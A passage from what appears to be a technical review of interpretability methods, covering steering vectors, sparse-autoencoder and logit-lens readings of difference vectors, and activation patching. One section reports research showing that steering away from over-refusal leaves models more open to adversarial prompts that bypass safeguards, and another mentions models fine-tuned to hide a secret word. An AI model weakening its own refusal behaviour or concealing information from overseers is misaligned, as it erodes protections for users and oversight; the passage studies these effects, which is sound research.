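Here v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how sensitive each logit is to each coordinate of the activation. If there is a direction v₀ that has no effect, so that J × v₀ = 0, then

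J × (v + v₀) = J × v + J × v₀ = J × v

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore gives another vector that steers just as v does. The null space of J is the set of all directions that, like v₀, have no effect.

The algebra is correct, but it requires an inert direction to exist. J has a row for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens and a column for each of only a few thousand coordinates, so it may have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large models are sensitive mainly to a few directions. That would make the other directions weak, but not necessarily inert. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to be inert for all of them.

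They estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they did not check whether this matches the null space of J. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still have a large effect. If each prompt supplied one activation, the estimate was bound to be large anyway, because 200 activations can vary along at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

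Their main experiment used vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random directions at right angles to each vector and had classifiers score the outputs for the trait. They compared the scores with and without the added direction using Cohen's d, which is the same ratio as d′, computed on the scores. Cohen's d averaged 0.119 on Llama and 0.131 on Qwen, and values below 0.2 usually count as negligible. There were 100 test prompts, and two unrelated samples of 100 outputs would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance. The added directions therefore had little detectable effect on the traits.

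This may show only that the added directions were too weak to matter. They had length 1, and the steering vector may have been much longer, because it was a mean difference that the published formula does not rescale. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested added directions as long as the vector and measured distances between logits, which allow a comparison with the unsteered model. For each model, the table gives the smallest and largest effect of the added direction, relative to the vector's own effect.

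| Model and trait | Distance from unsteered to steered | Further distance after adding the direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 1.05 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.54 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 0.84 |

A random direction of the same length as the steering vector moved the logits about as far on Qwen and more than half as far on Llama. The random directions were not inert, so the proof does not apply to them.

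Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding a direction to the vector changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular one of that length. So the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the logits were equally sensitive to all directions, and on Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. Only the lower values on Llama suggest that the added directions were unusually weak.

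Their most surprising result concerns two sentiment vectors for Llama, one a mean difference and the other a first principal component. The vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, but their outputs differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. This could happen if neither vector had much effect, because the comparison measures how far apart the two sets of outputs were, not how far either had moved from the unsteered model's outputs.

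The null-space argument could in principle explain this pair, but only if most of each vector has no effect. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.54 to have exactly the same effect, the part that produces it can make up at most 23 percent of each one's squared length. That is hard to reconcile with the logit distances, which were large even for random directions.

The seven prompt types are better evidence that different vectors can be equally successful, because Braun and colleagues measured every effect against the unsteered model. But they also found that the vectors' effects were much less correlated across individual questions than across datasets, where the correlation was high. On individual questions, some pairs of vectors even had negatively correlated effects. Vectors with similar average success can therefore change different answers, and we cannot tell from the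 average alone which of them, if any, represents the behaviour.

### Do models treat contrastive directions differently?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that a model reacts differently to vectors from contrast pairs than to random directions, which is evidence against nearly all directions being interchangeable. They gradually turned an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the activation at the second-to-last layer changed. Small turns had almost no effect. On Gemma-2-9B, directions for wealth and gender produced a larger response than random directions at every angle for most of the texts, so a smaller turn was enough to produce the same response.

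A model could be sensitive to a direction for reasons unrelated to the concept, so their main test compares pure directions with mixtures. Let a₁ and a₂ be the pushes that reach a fixed response along each of two directions alone. If a mixed push with components x and y reaches the same response, they model it as

(x/a₁)ᵖ + (y/a₂)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, a mixture of the two directions works as well as either one alone, after adjusting for their separate sensitivities. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push to have the same effect, which suggests that the original directions have a special role in the model.

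The median p was 2.30 for 318 pairs of contrastive directions and 2.02 for random directions. The contrastive directions covered languages, programming languages and concepts such as gender and verb tense. The most informative control was the average of 30 differences between randomly paired texts, which involves the same arithmetic as a contrastive vector but no shared concept. Its median was also 2.02, so subtraction doesn't raise p unless the paired texts differ in a consistent way. The contrastive result held on five other models.

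The effect is small, however. When the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction does, or about 5 percent larger at p = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that imperfect vectors lower p. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. They put little weight on the exact values because the toy model is very different from a language model.

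This is good evidence that contrast pairs can find directions that matter in the model, but it doesn't show whether a vector has the right label. A topic may be a feature too, so a vector that mostly represents the topic could also pass the test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that a high p is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

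### What side effects reveal

Another way to examine a vector is to check what else it changes. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, did this for over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests because they sound dangerous. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests.
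- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives a change in the inputs, such as prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The study tested five steering methods on four models. Steering generally reduced over-refusal, and in most cases the models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests. But the models also became more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, a change the usual checks would not have detected.

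A vector that makes refusal less likely for every request could produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses when some internal signal exceeds a threshold. The signal is far above the threshold for plainly harmful requests, but only just above it for harmless requests that sound alarming and for disguised harmful requests. Lowering the signal slightly for every request would fix the over-refusal, and the model would still refuse plainly harmful requests, but it would start to comply with the disguised ones. The first two kinds of test cannot distinguish such a vector from one that isolates over-refusal.

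The weakness remained even when the methods tried to preserve genuine refusal. One method computed separate mean differences for over-refusal and genuine refusal, then projected the second out of the first. This protects the refusal direction estimated from ordinary harmful requests. But a model may process disguised harmful requests differently, and the projection doesn't protect the parts of that processing that ordinary requests don't share.

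## Can a difference vector be read with tools made for whole activations?

Side effects can show that a vector contains more than its label suggests, but not what the extra content is. To identify it, researchers also read steering vectors directly with the tools they use on ordinary activations. These tools accept a difference vector because it has the same number of coordinates as an activation. But a difference vector lacks the offset that activations share, usually has a much smaller norm, and can contain features with negative coefficients.

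### How a sparse autoencoder reads an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation a into a long list f of feature values, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation, â:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc measures one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ replaces negative values (and in some designs small positive ones) with zero, so the decoder can add features but never subtract them. The biases b_enc and b_dec are learned in training and are the same for every input.

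The encoder's bias depends on the shared offset. Suppose an activation consists of the offset o and everything else, r. For a feature with encoder row w and bias b, the value before σ is

w · o + w · r + b

The first term is the same for every input, so training makes b roughly cancel it, which leaves w · r. A difference vector v has no offset, but the encoder still adds the bias:

w · v + b ≈ w · v − w · o

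If w · o is large and negative, the feature will be active for almost any difference vector. If it is large and positive, the bias can keep the feature inactive even when the vector contains it.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave the first clear account of this problem in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They made a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran it through a public autoencoder with 16,384 features. They then ran a vector of zeros through the same autoencoder. Any features active for that vector must come from the bias. The table lists the five most active features for the steering vector, and its last column subtracts the bias's share.

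| Feature | Steering vector | Vector of zeros | Due to the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | at most 10.74 | at least 11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |

Only about 6 of the 95 units on the top feature come from the steering vector. Feature 7589 ranks fourth even though the vector points slightly away from it. Someone who looked up the top two features to learn what corrigibility consists of would learn only about the bias. The same two features ranked highest for all seven behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested.

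All seven vectors were far shorter than ordinary activations, but stretching them would not remove the error. It would multiply w · v and leave the error, −w · o, unchanged. Even at ten times its length, the corrigibility vector would contribute about 60 units to feature 4888, compared with 89 from the bias. Adding an average activation back to the vector would work better, because w · (v + o) + b ≈ w · v, but it would not solve the problem of features that the vector subtracts.

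### Features with a minus sign

Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2 percent of the features active on either side of the contrast pairs were more active on the negative side. These features need negative coefficients in the steering vector, but the autoencoder gives them zero. Even among the 100 features that differed most between the two sides, 44 to 58 were more active on the negative side, depending on the behaviour.

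A negative coefficient can also make an unrelated feature appear. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (−0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is −0.8. Suppose also that there are no biases and the encoder uses the same two directions. The negative prompt contains 5 units of feature 1, and the positive prompt contains neither feature.

| Input | Feature 1 before σ | Feature 2 before σ | Result after σ |
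|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Negative prompt, (5, 0) | 5 | −4 | 5 units of feature 1 |
| Difference, (−5, 0) | −5 | 4 | 4 units of feature 2 |

The correct reading of the difference is minus 5 units of feature 1, but the autoencoder activates feature 2, which was in neither prompt. The same error occurred in practice with the corrigibility vector. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, and feature 3517 was rarely active on either. Their directions have a cosine of −0.82, so the autoencoder left out feature 14004 and showed feature 3517 as active.

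Whether it is a mistake to read feature 2 in the vector depends on the activation the vector is added to. Adding (−5, 0) to an activation of (5, 0) removes feature 1, as the correct reading implies. Adding it to (0, 0) gives (−5, 0), which the autoencoder encodes as 4 units of feature 2. If the model's later layers respond to that activation as they would to feature 2, steering does introduce feature 2. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. If it holds, some steering vectors have no single interpretation that is correct for every prompt.

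### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the second set of feature values from the first. In the toy example, this gives the correct values: 0 − 5 = −5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. The encoder receives only whole activations, so its bias has an offset to cancel, and subtracting afterwards allows negative coefficients.

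The cost is a second reconstruction error. If e⁺ and e⁻ are the parts of the two activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, then

a⁺ − a⁻ = W_dec(f⁺ − f⁻) + (e⁺ − e⁻)

The decoder's bias cancels in the subtraction, but the reconstruction errors cancel only to the extent that they are alike. Suppose each activation has length 100, their difference has length 20, and the autoencoder misses 10 percent of each activation's squared length. Each error then has a length of about 32. If the two errors are unrelated, their difference has a length of about 45, more than twice as long as the vector the researcher wants to read. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the length of their difference falls to about 14. Close matching therefore reduces the remaining error, as it does with noise, and so does averaging.

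In image models, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers only when the reconstruction error is low, and otherwise uses the unsteered model. With autoencoders suited to the images, steering improved accuracy on all six datasets.

Several methods for language models encode activations before taking the difference. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) encodes both members of each contrast pair and keeps the features whose difference varies least from pair to pair. This also favours any confound that is present in every pair. Zhao and colleagues' denoising method also compares features after encoding.

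Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares how often each autoencoder feature is active in two sets of texts, and builds a vector that should move one set's rates towards the other's. Morise tested these vectors by steering Llama 3.1 8B to ask a particular type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives, without naming the type in the prompt. They outperformed Zhao and colleagues' method on six of the seven types. Since both methods use an autoencoder, this result doesn't show whether either improves on an ordinary mean difference.

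Encoding in the right order better describes how two sets of activations differ, but a feature that differs between them may not steer in the expected direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by their regression coefficients and then steered with those features. Across four sets of results, the coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs for 21 to 50 percent of task-feature pairs.

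Another solution is to train the autoencoder on differences, as researchers also do when they compare two models. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each token's activation in a positive text with the most similar one from a negative text, subtracted, and trained a small autoencoder with 16 features on the differences. They left out the decoder's bias and did not centre the data. The coefficients still can't be negative, but that matters less because training can give a feature a direction that points away from a concept.

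For medical texts minus general instructions, the autoencoder found separate components for cell signalling, treatments, diseases and references to research. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered with each component and had a judge model name the main concept that the steering introduced into each of 128 answers. In seven of eight settings, the concepts named for the components were more alike than those named for the mean-difference vector. Part of this gain came from using judge models to discard poor components, but the autoencoder's components still did better in most settings than randomly chosen differences filtered in the same way.

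### Reading a vector through the output vocabulary

An older tool, the logit lens, treats a vector from inside the model as if it had reached the output. It applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. In many recent models the normalisation is

norm(x) = g × x / rms(x)

where rms(x) is the root mean square of the coordinates and g holds a learned weight for each coordinate. Dividing by rms(x) makes this nonlinear, so norm(a − b) is not norm(a) − norm(b). Take a = (10, 2) and b = (10, 0), where the first coordinate is the offset, and set all the weights to 1. Normalising first and then subtracting gives about (−0.03, 0.28). Normalising the difference gives (0, 1.41), which is five times as large and omits the slight drop in the first coordinate. The scores for a difference vector therefore say little about how far adding it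 would move the output.

The ranking of tokens is more reliable, because the division in the normalisation scales every score for a single vector by the same factor. The normalisation's learned weights do affect the ranking. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reports that Gemma 2 multiplies coordinates by one plus a weight that ranges from about −1.10 to 81.50, and calls the output matrix without this step "the incorrect lens". Some other models use a normalisation that also adds a constant, which affects the token list whatever the vector is.

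Unlike an autoencoder, a vocabulary readout doesn't need the shared offset, and removing it made the story vectors from GPT-2 XL easier to read. Results for other vectors vary. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely promoted words for caution in several languages, but vectors for other tasks did not look interpretable. That study applied the output matrix without normalising first, which may have contributed to the failures. *SV-Detect* (2026) included the normalisation when it read vectors that separate AI-written from human text, but it still warns that the tokens at any single layer are noisy, and it relies on patterns that recur across layers.

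*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the clearest failures. Nadaf tested six models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or plural, and subtracted activations on bare prompts from activations on prompts with worked examples. Even vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy produced incoherent token lists when decoded. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. This is plausible, since no fixed list could contain the right antonym for every word. The vectors also steered best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32, so the layers in between could turn an instruction into an answer.

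*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* seems to contradict this, because it found correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between a logit-lens measure and how well a concept could be steered. But it tested whether steering promoted a particular target token, where a vocabulary readout should work best. A readable token list is therefore useful evidence about a vector, but an unreadable one doesn't show that the vector is empty or useless.

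Nadaf also tried a tuned lens, which corrects each layer's activations before reading them. It made the answer readable in only 1 of 14 cases where steering worked but the ordinary lens failed. This test used whole activations. A tuned lens includes a constant learned from such activations, so using it on a difference vector would cause the same error as using the autoencoder on one. Correcting both activations before subtracting cancels the constant.

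### Models that describe activations in words

The newest tools are language models that describe activations in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write the description and a second to reconstruct the activation from it. The method rescales every activation to the same length, so it doesn't matter that a difference vector is short, but the vector still lacks the offset that whole activations have. The descriptions also contain invented details, so comparing the descriptions of two activations could show differences that the activations don't have.

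*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested these describers on vector arithmetic, starting with analogies such as "king" plus "woman" minus "man". On four models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions named the target word (here, "queen") when the activations came from the words themselves, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. So the describer can handle subtraction. But adding two activations and subtracting one leaves exactly one copy of the offset (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), so this test doesn't show whether the describer can read vectors without it.

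In a second test, Blasi Núñez and colleagues took models fine-tuned to hide a secret word and removed the offset by subtracting the original model's activations on the same prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, only 9.2 percent of the descriptions named the word. After the describer was trained further on a mixture of analogies and differences from other secret-keeping models, this rose to 35.8 percent, while mentions of the other models' words mostly stayed below 2 percent. On Gemma 3 12B, the rate of naming the hidden word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent. They suspected that the missing shared component was part of the difficulty. The gain on Qwen fits this, but the training also rewarded the describer for naming the hidden word, which could have helped by itself.

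Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, have worked somewhat better on differences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an oracle only on whole activations, then gave it the difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned on harmful advice and those of the original model. An agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and matched an existing method designed for such differences. In Blasi Núñez and colleagues' version of the test, the existing method averaged 3.55, an oracle 3.18 and the describer 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The describer's output typically read like a description of a piece of writing. It began with a genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning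 only in passing.

To avoid reading a bare difference, one can add the vector to a running model and describe the whole activation that results. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B with vectors for 58 concepts. Their describer was trained on activations from layer 24, but it named the added concept more reliably from layers 12 and 18. Activations from a steered run include the offset, but they also carry everything else about the prompt, so the description has to be compared with one from an unsteered run to tell what the vector contributed.

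## In activation patching, what does the choice of corrupted run reveal and hide?

Activation patching uses a baseline to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, rather than to make a vector for reading or steering. A researcher copies one component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. The baseline is a run on an altered prompt, and the alteration determines which components patching can detect.

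### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt that it completes correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.

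If the third run produces "Paris", the component carries something that matters for the answer. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones matter.

The most common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers usually rescale it:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises it to −2 scores 0.25.

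The logit difference is also a subtraction, and it cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that promotes all city names. Researchers usually want this, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that a patch that merely damages the model will look helpful, because it lowers the logit of the wrong answer, which the corrupted model favours. In the example above, a patch that left the model unable to choose between Paris and Rome would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5. The paper advises checking each answer's logit separately.

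### Where the subtraction is

None of the three runs subtracts one activation from another. But overwriting the corrupted activation with the clean one is the same as adding the difference between them. If M is the measure as a function of one component's activation, then

effect = M(clean activation) − M(corrupted activation)

≈ gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The gradient lists how fast M changes with each coordinate of the activation. The second line is the formula for attribution patching, which approximates exact patching. It is faster because it gets all the gradients from one backward pass through the model, while exact patching needs a separate run for every component.

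Attribution patching multiplies the output's sensitivity to a component by the difference in that component's activation between the two runs. If the activation is the same in both, the score is zero, however much the output depends on the component. Exact patching also gives zero in this case, because it replaces the activation with an identical one. A zero can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the component or that it does, but the component's activation is the same on both prompts.

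Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which the model completes with "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which it completes with "America". This finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It misses components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Even if the activation of a component that detects the answer is a country did vary a little, the logit difference would not show its effect, because the component raises the logits of "Germany" and "America" alike.

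In the toy model of subtraction, this was the case where the baseline also contains the target. In patching, researchers often do this deliberately. Overwriting a component with zeros or an average disturbs everything it does, whereas overwriting it with activations from a well-chosen prompt isolates one of its functions. For "The Colosseum is in", changing the landmark to the Louvre finds the parts that look up the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian finds the parts that represent its language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" finds the parts that select which fact to recall. The last comparison is closer to what someone looking for the "country" component would need.

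### One sentence, five corruptions

The most studied example is indirect object identification, a name-completion task. The model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the prompt, each of which traces a different property.

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes | What stays the same | What patching traces |
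|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names | The first name repeats | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name repeats | Both names and their order | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The two names trade places | The answer is the second name | The answer's name but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | The first two names | Whether a name repeats at all |
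| Alice and Bob … Charlie | The names, and none repeats | The rest of the sentence | All the parts specific to the task |

Suppose one head detects that the first name repeats. It would score zero with the first and third corruptions, where the first name also repeats, but could score highly with the other three. A component that predicts the next word will be a name would score zero with all five.

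*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with two corruptions, one swapping the correct answer's symbol and the other its content. The paper notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". A benchmark has to choose one definition of the task. MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate components, fixes one corrupted prompt for each example, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). This makes the methods comparable, but their ranking could change with different corrupted prompts.

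### Why the two directions disagree

Denoising means copying clean activations into a corrupted run, and noising means copying corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Despite their names, both methods work with any kind of corruption, including one that adds no noise.

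To show that the two can disagree, they imagine components A and B that both feed into C. In the table, 1 means a clean value and 0 a corrupted one. The third row adds a case where A and B each contribute half.

| Circuit | Clean output | Corrupted output | Output after restoring A alone | Output after corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
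| C = half of A + half of B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the AND circuit, denoising misses A because restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted, but noising detects it. In the OR circuit, noising misses A because B is enough by itself, but denoising detects it. The two directions give the same result only when the components' contributions are additive.

They disagree because noising measures the effect of A while everything else is clean, and denoising measures it while everything else is corrupted:

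noising effect = M(A clean, rest clean) − M(A corrupted, rest clean)

denoising effect = M(A clean, rest corrupted) − M(A corrupted, rest corrupted)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction between A and the rest of the run, the "difference in a difference" from the brain-scanning studies. It is 1 for the AND circuit, −1 for the OR circuit and 0 for the sum. Patching in only one direction can't separate a component's own effect from this interaction.

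The corrupted prompt also affects how often noising and denoising disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising finds both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, whose saved activation already reflects everything before it. Restoring the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing.

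If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough, so denoising finds it. But "Peace" scores zero in both directions because it is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like this for exploring a model. To confirm that a proposed circuit is complete, they recommend prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

OR circuits are a practical problem because models have backup components. When researchers disable a head that copies the answer in the name task, other heads partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these heads made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so noising would show only the remaining 30 percent.

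In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections between components. They patched GPT-2 small in both directions on the name task and labelled the connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as sums. They checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two sum connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect.

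The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as we would expect of backups, while AND connections tended to join components with different functions. The labels depend on finding equally many connections in each direction, since otherwise a connection can be missing from one list only because that list is shorter.

Chen and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts. Adding denoising produced circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from noising alone, but did more damage when removed. Testing only whether a circuit works by itself would not detect the missing redundant parts.

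### What attribution patching adds

Attribution patching depends on the corrupted prompt in the same way as exact patching, but it also has an approximation error because it uses a gradient, which measures the slope at a single point. In the clean run of an OR circuit, a small reduction in A changes nothing, so the slope is zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods completely miss OR connections when noising and AND connections when denoising, while some slower methods find at least part of each.

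Several studies have compared the approximation with exact patching:

- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied it to connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation with the exact scores (R² = 0.27). The estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.
- *AtP* (2024) describes two ways to miss an important component. Attention can be saturated, so that a small change has almost no effect but a full patch does. A component's direct effect on the output can also cancel against its indirect effect through later layers when the gradient adds them together.
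- Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on the five most important components was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects.

A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked seventh in Zhang and Wang's exact test on the name task. Attribution patching, which approximates that test, underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Anyone using the approximation to shortlist heads would probably have missed this one.

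Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends in response to the patch. If δ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one, or the reverse when noising, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H, the Hessian, records how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. One more backward pass is enough to compute this term, and adding it to the estimate moved the head from 27th place to 12th. The correction assumes that δ is not too large. On the name task in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, although splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought it down to 18 percent.

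*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of attribution patching's error on GPT-2, and that a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another. A few exact measurements can therefore correct many estimates. These corrections all bring the estimate closer to the exact patching score, so they can't recover a component that the choice of prompt has cancelled.

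### Noise or a similar name?

Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the key tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them at the input), with the noise scaled to three times the embeddings' standard deviation. The other replaces the key tokens with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum".

Zhang and Nanda first looked at factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had corrupted prompts with noise and argued from the results that models recall facts in the early and middle MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. They saw the same clear peak with noise, around layer 16, but it hardly stood out when they used similar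 names instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

This may be because the two methods cancel different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so swapping them preserves much of the relevant information. Noise destroys more of it, which gives the patch more to restore. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern reversed for arithmetic. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave effects up to four times more concentrated than noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also produces activations unlike any the model has learned to handle, and they recommend replacement where possible.

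The peak also depends on how many layers are restored together. With noise as the corruption, restoring three, five or ten layers at once gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects, and restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak. The evidence that middle layers store facts therefore depends partly on the choice of corruption and partly on an interaction between layers.

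On the name task in GPT-2 small, they patched one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table gives the results for the logit difference. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within it, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Corrupted tokens | Method | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
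| The repeated name | Similar name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The repeated name | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The first two names | Other names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The first two names | Noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

With this measure, noise and replacement differ by a single head. They disagree more when the measure is the probability of the right answer. Under noise, heads 8.10 and 9.9 then also drop off the list of helpful heads, and 0.10 joins the list of harmful ones. Earlier work had found that 0.10 helps by signalling that a name has come up twice, but under noise, restoring its clean activation lowered the probability of the right answer. The effect was also negative, but smaller, when measured by logit difference. The head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, so the noise may disrupt its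 normal behaviour.

Replacement can also hide harmful heads when effects are measured in probability. After a similar name replaces the repeated one, the probability of the original answer is only 0.03 on average, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold. Noise leaves the probability at 0.13, so patching a harmful head can lower it by more.

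The choice of which tokens to corrupt mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement. When the repeated name was corrupted, patching found only one of the three main heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) that copy the answer to the output. Patching found all three when the first two names were corrupted, but it missed the heads in layers 7 and 8 that keep those three from copying the repeated name.

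The AND circuit suggests why. In the second experiment, the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring a head that steers later heads away from "John" leaves them with no "Mary" to copy. Only a head whose saved output already contains the name can restore it. All the heads detected in the name-task experiments belong to one circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by hand, so each corruption revealed a different part of that circuit, and none revealed all of it.

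On a third task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one. With the logit difference as the metric, five heads appeared helpful under noise and five under replacement, with three heads in both sets. Three heads also appeared harmful under noise, but none did under replacement.

### Do conclusions change with the corruption?

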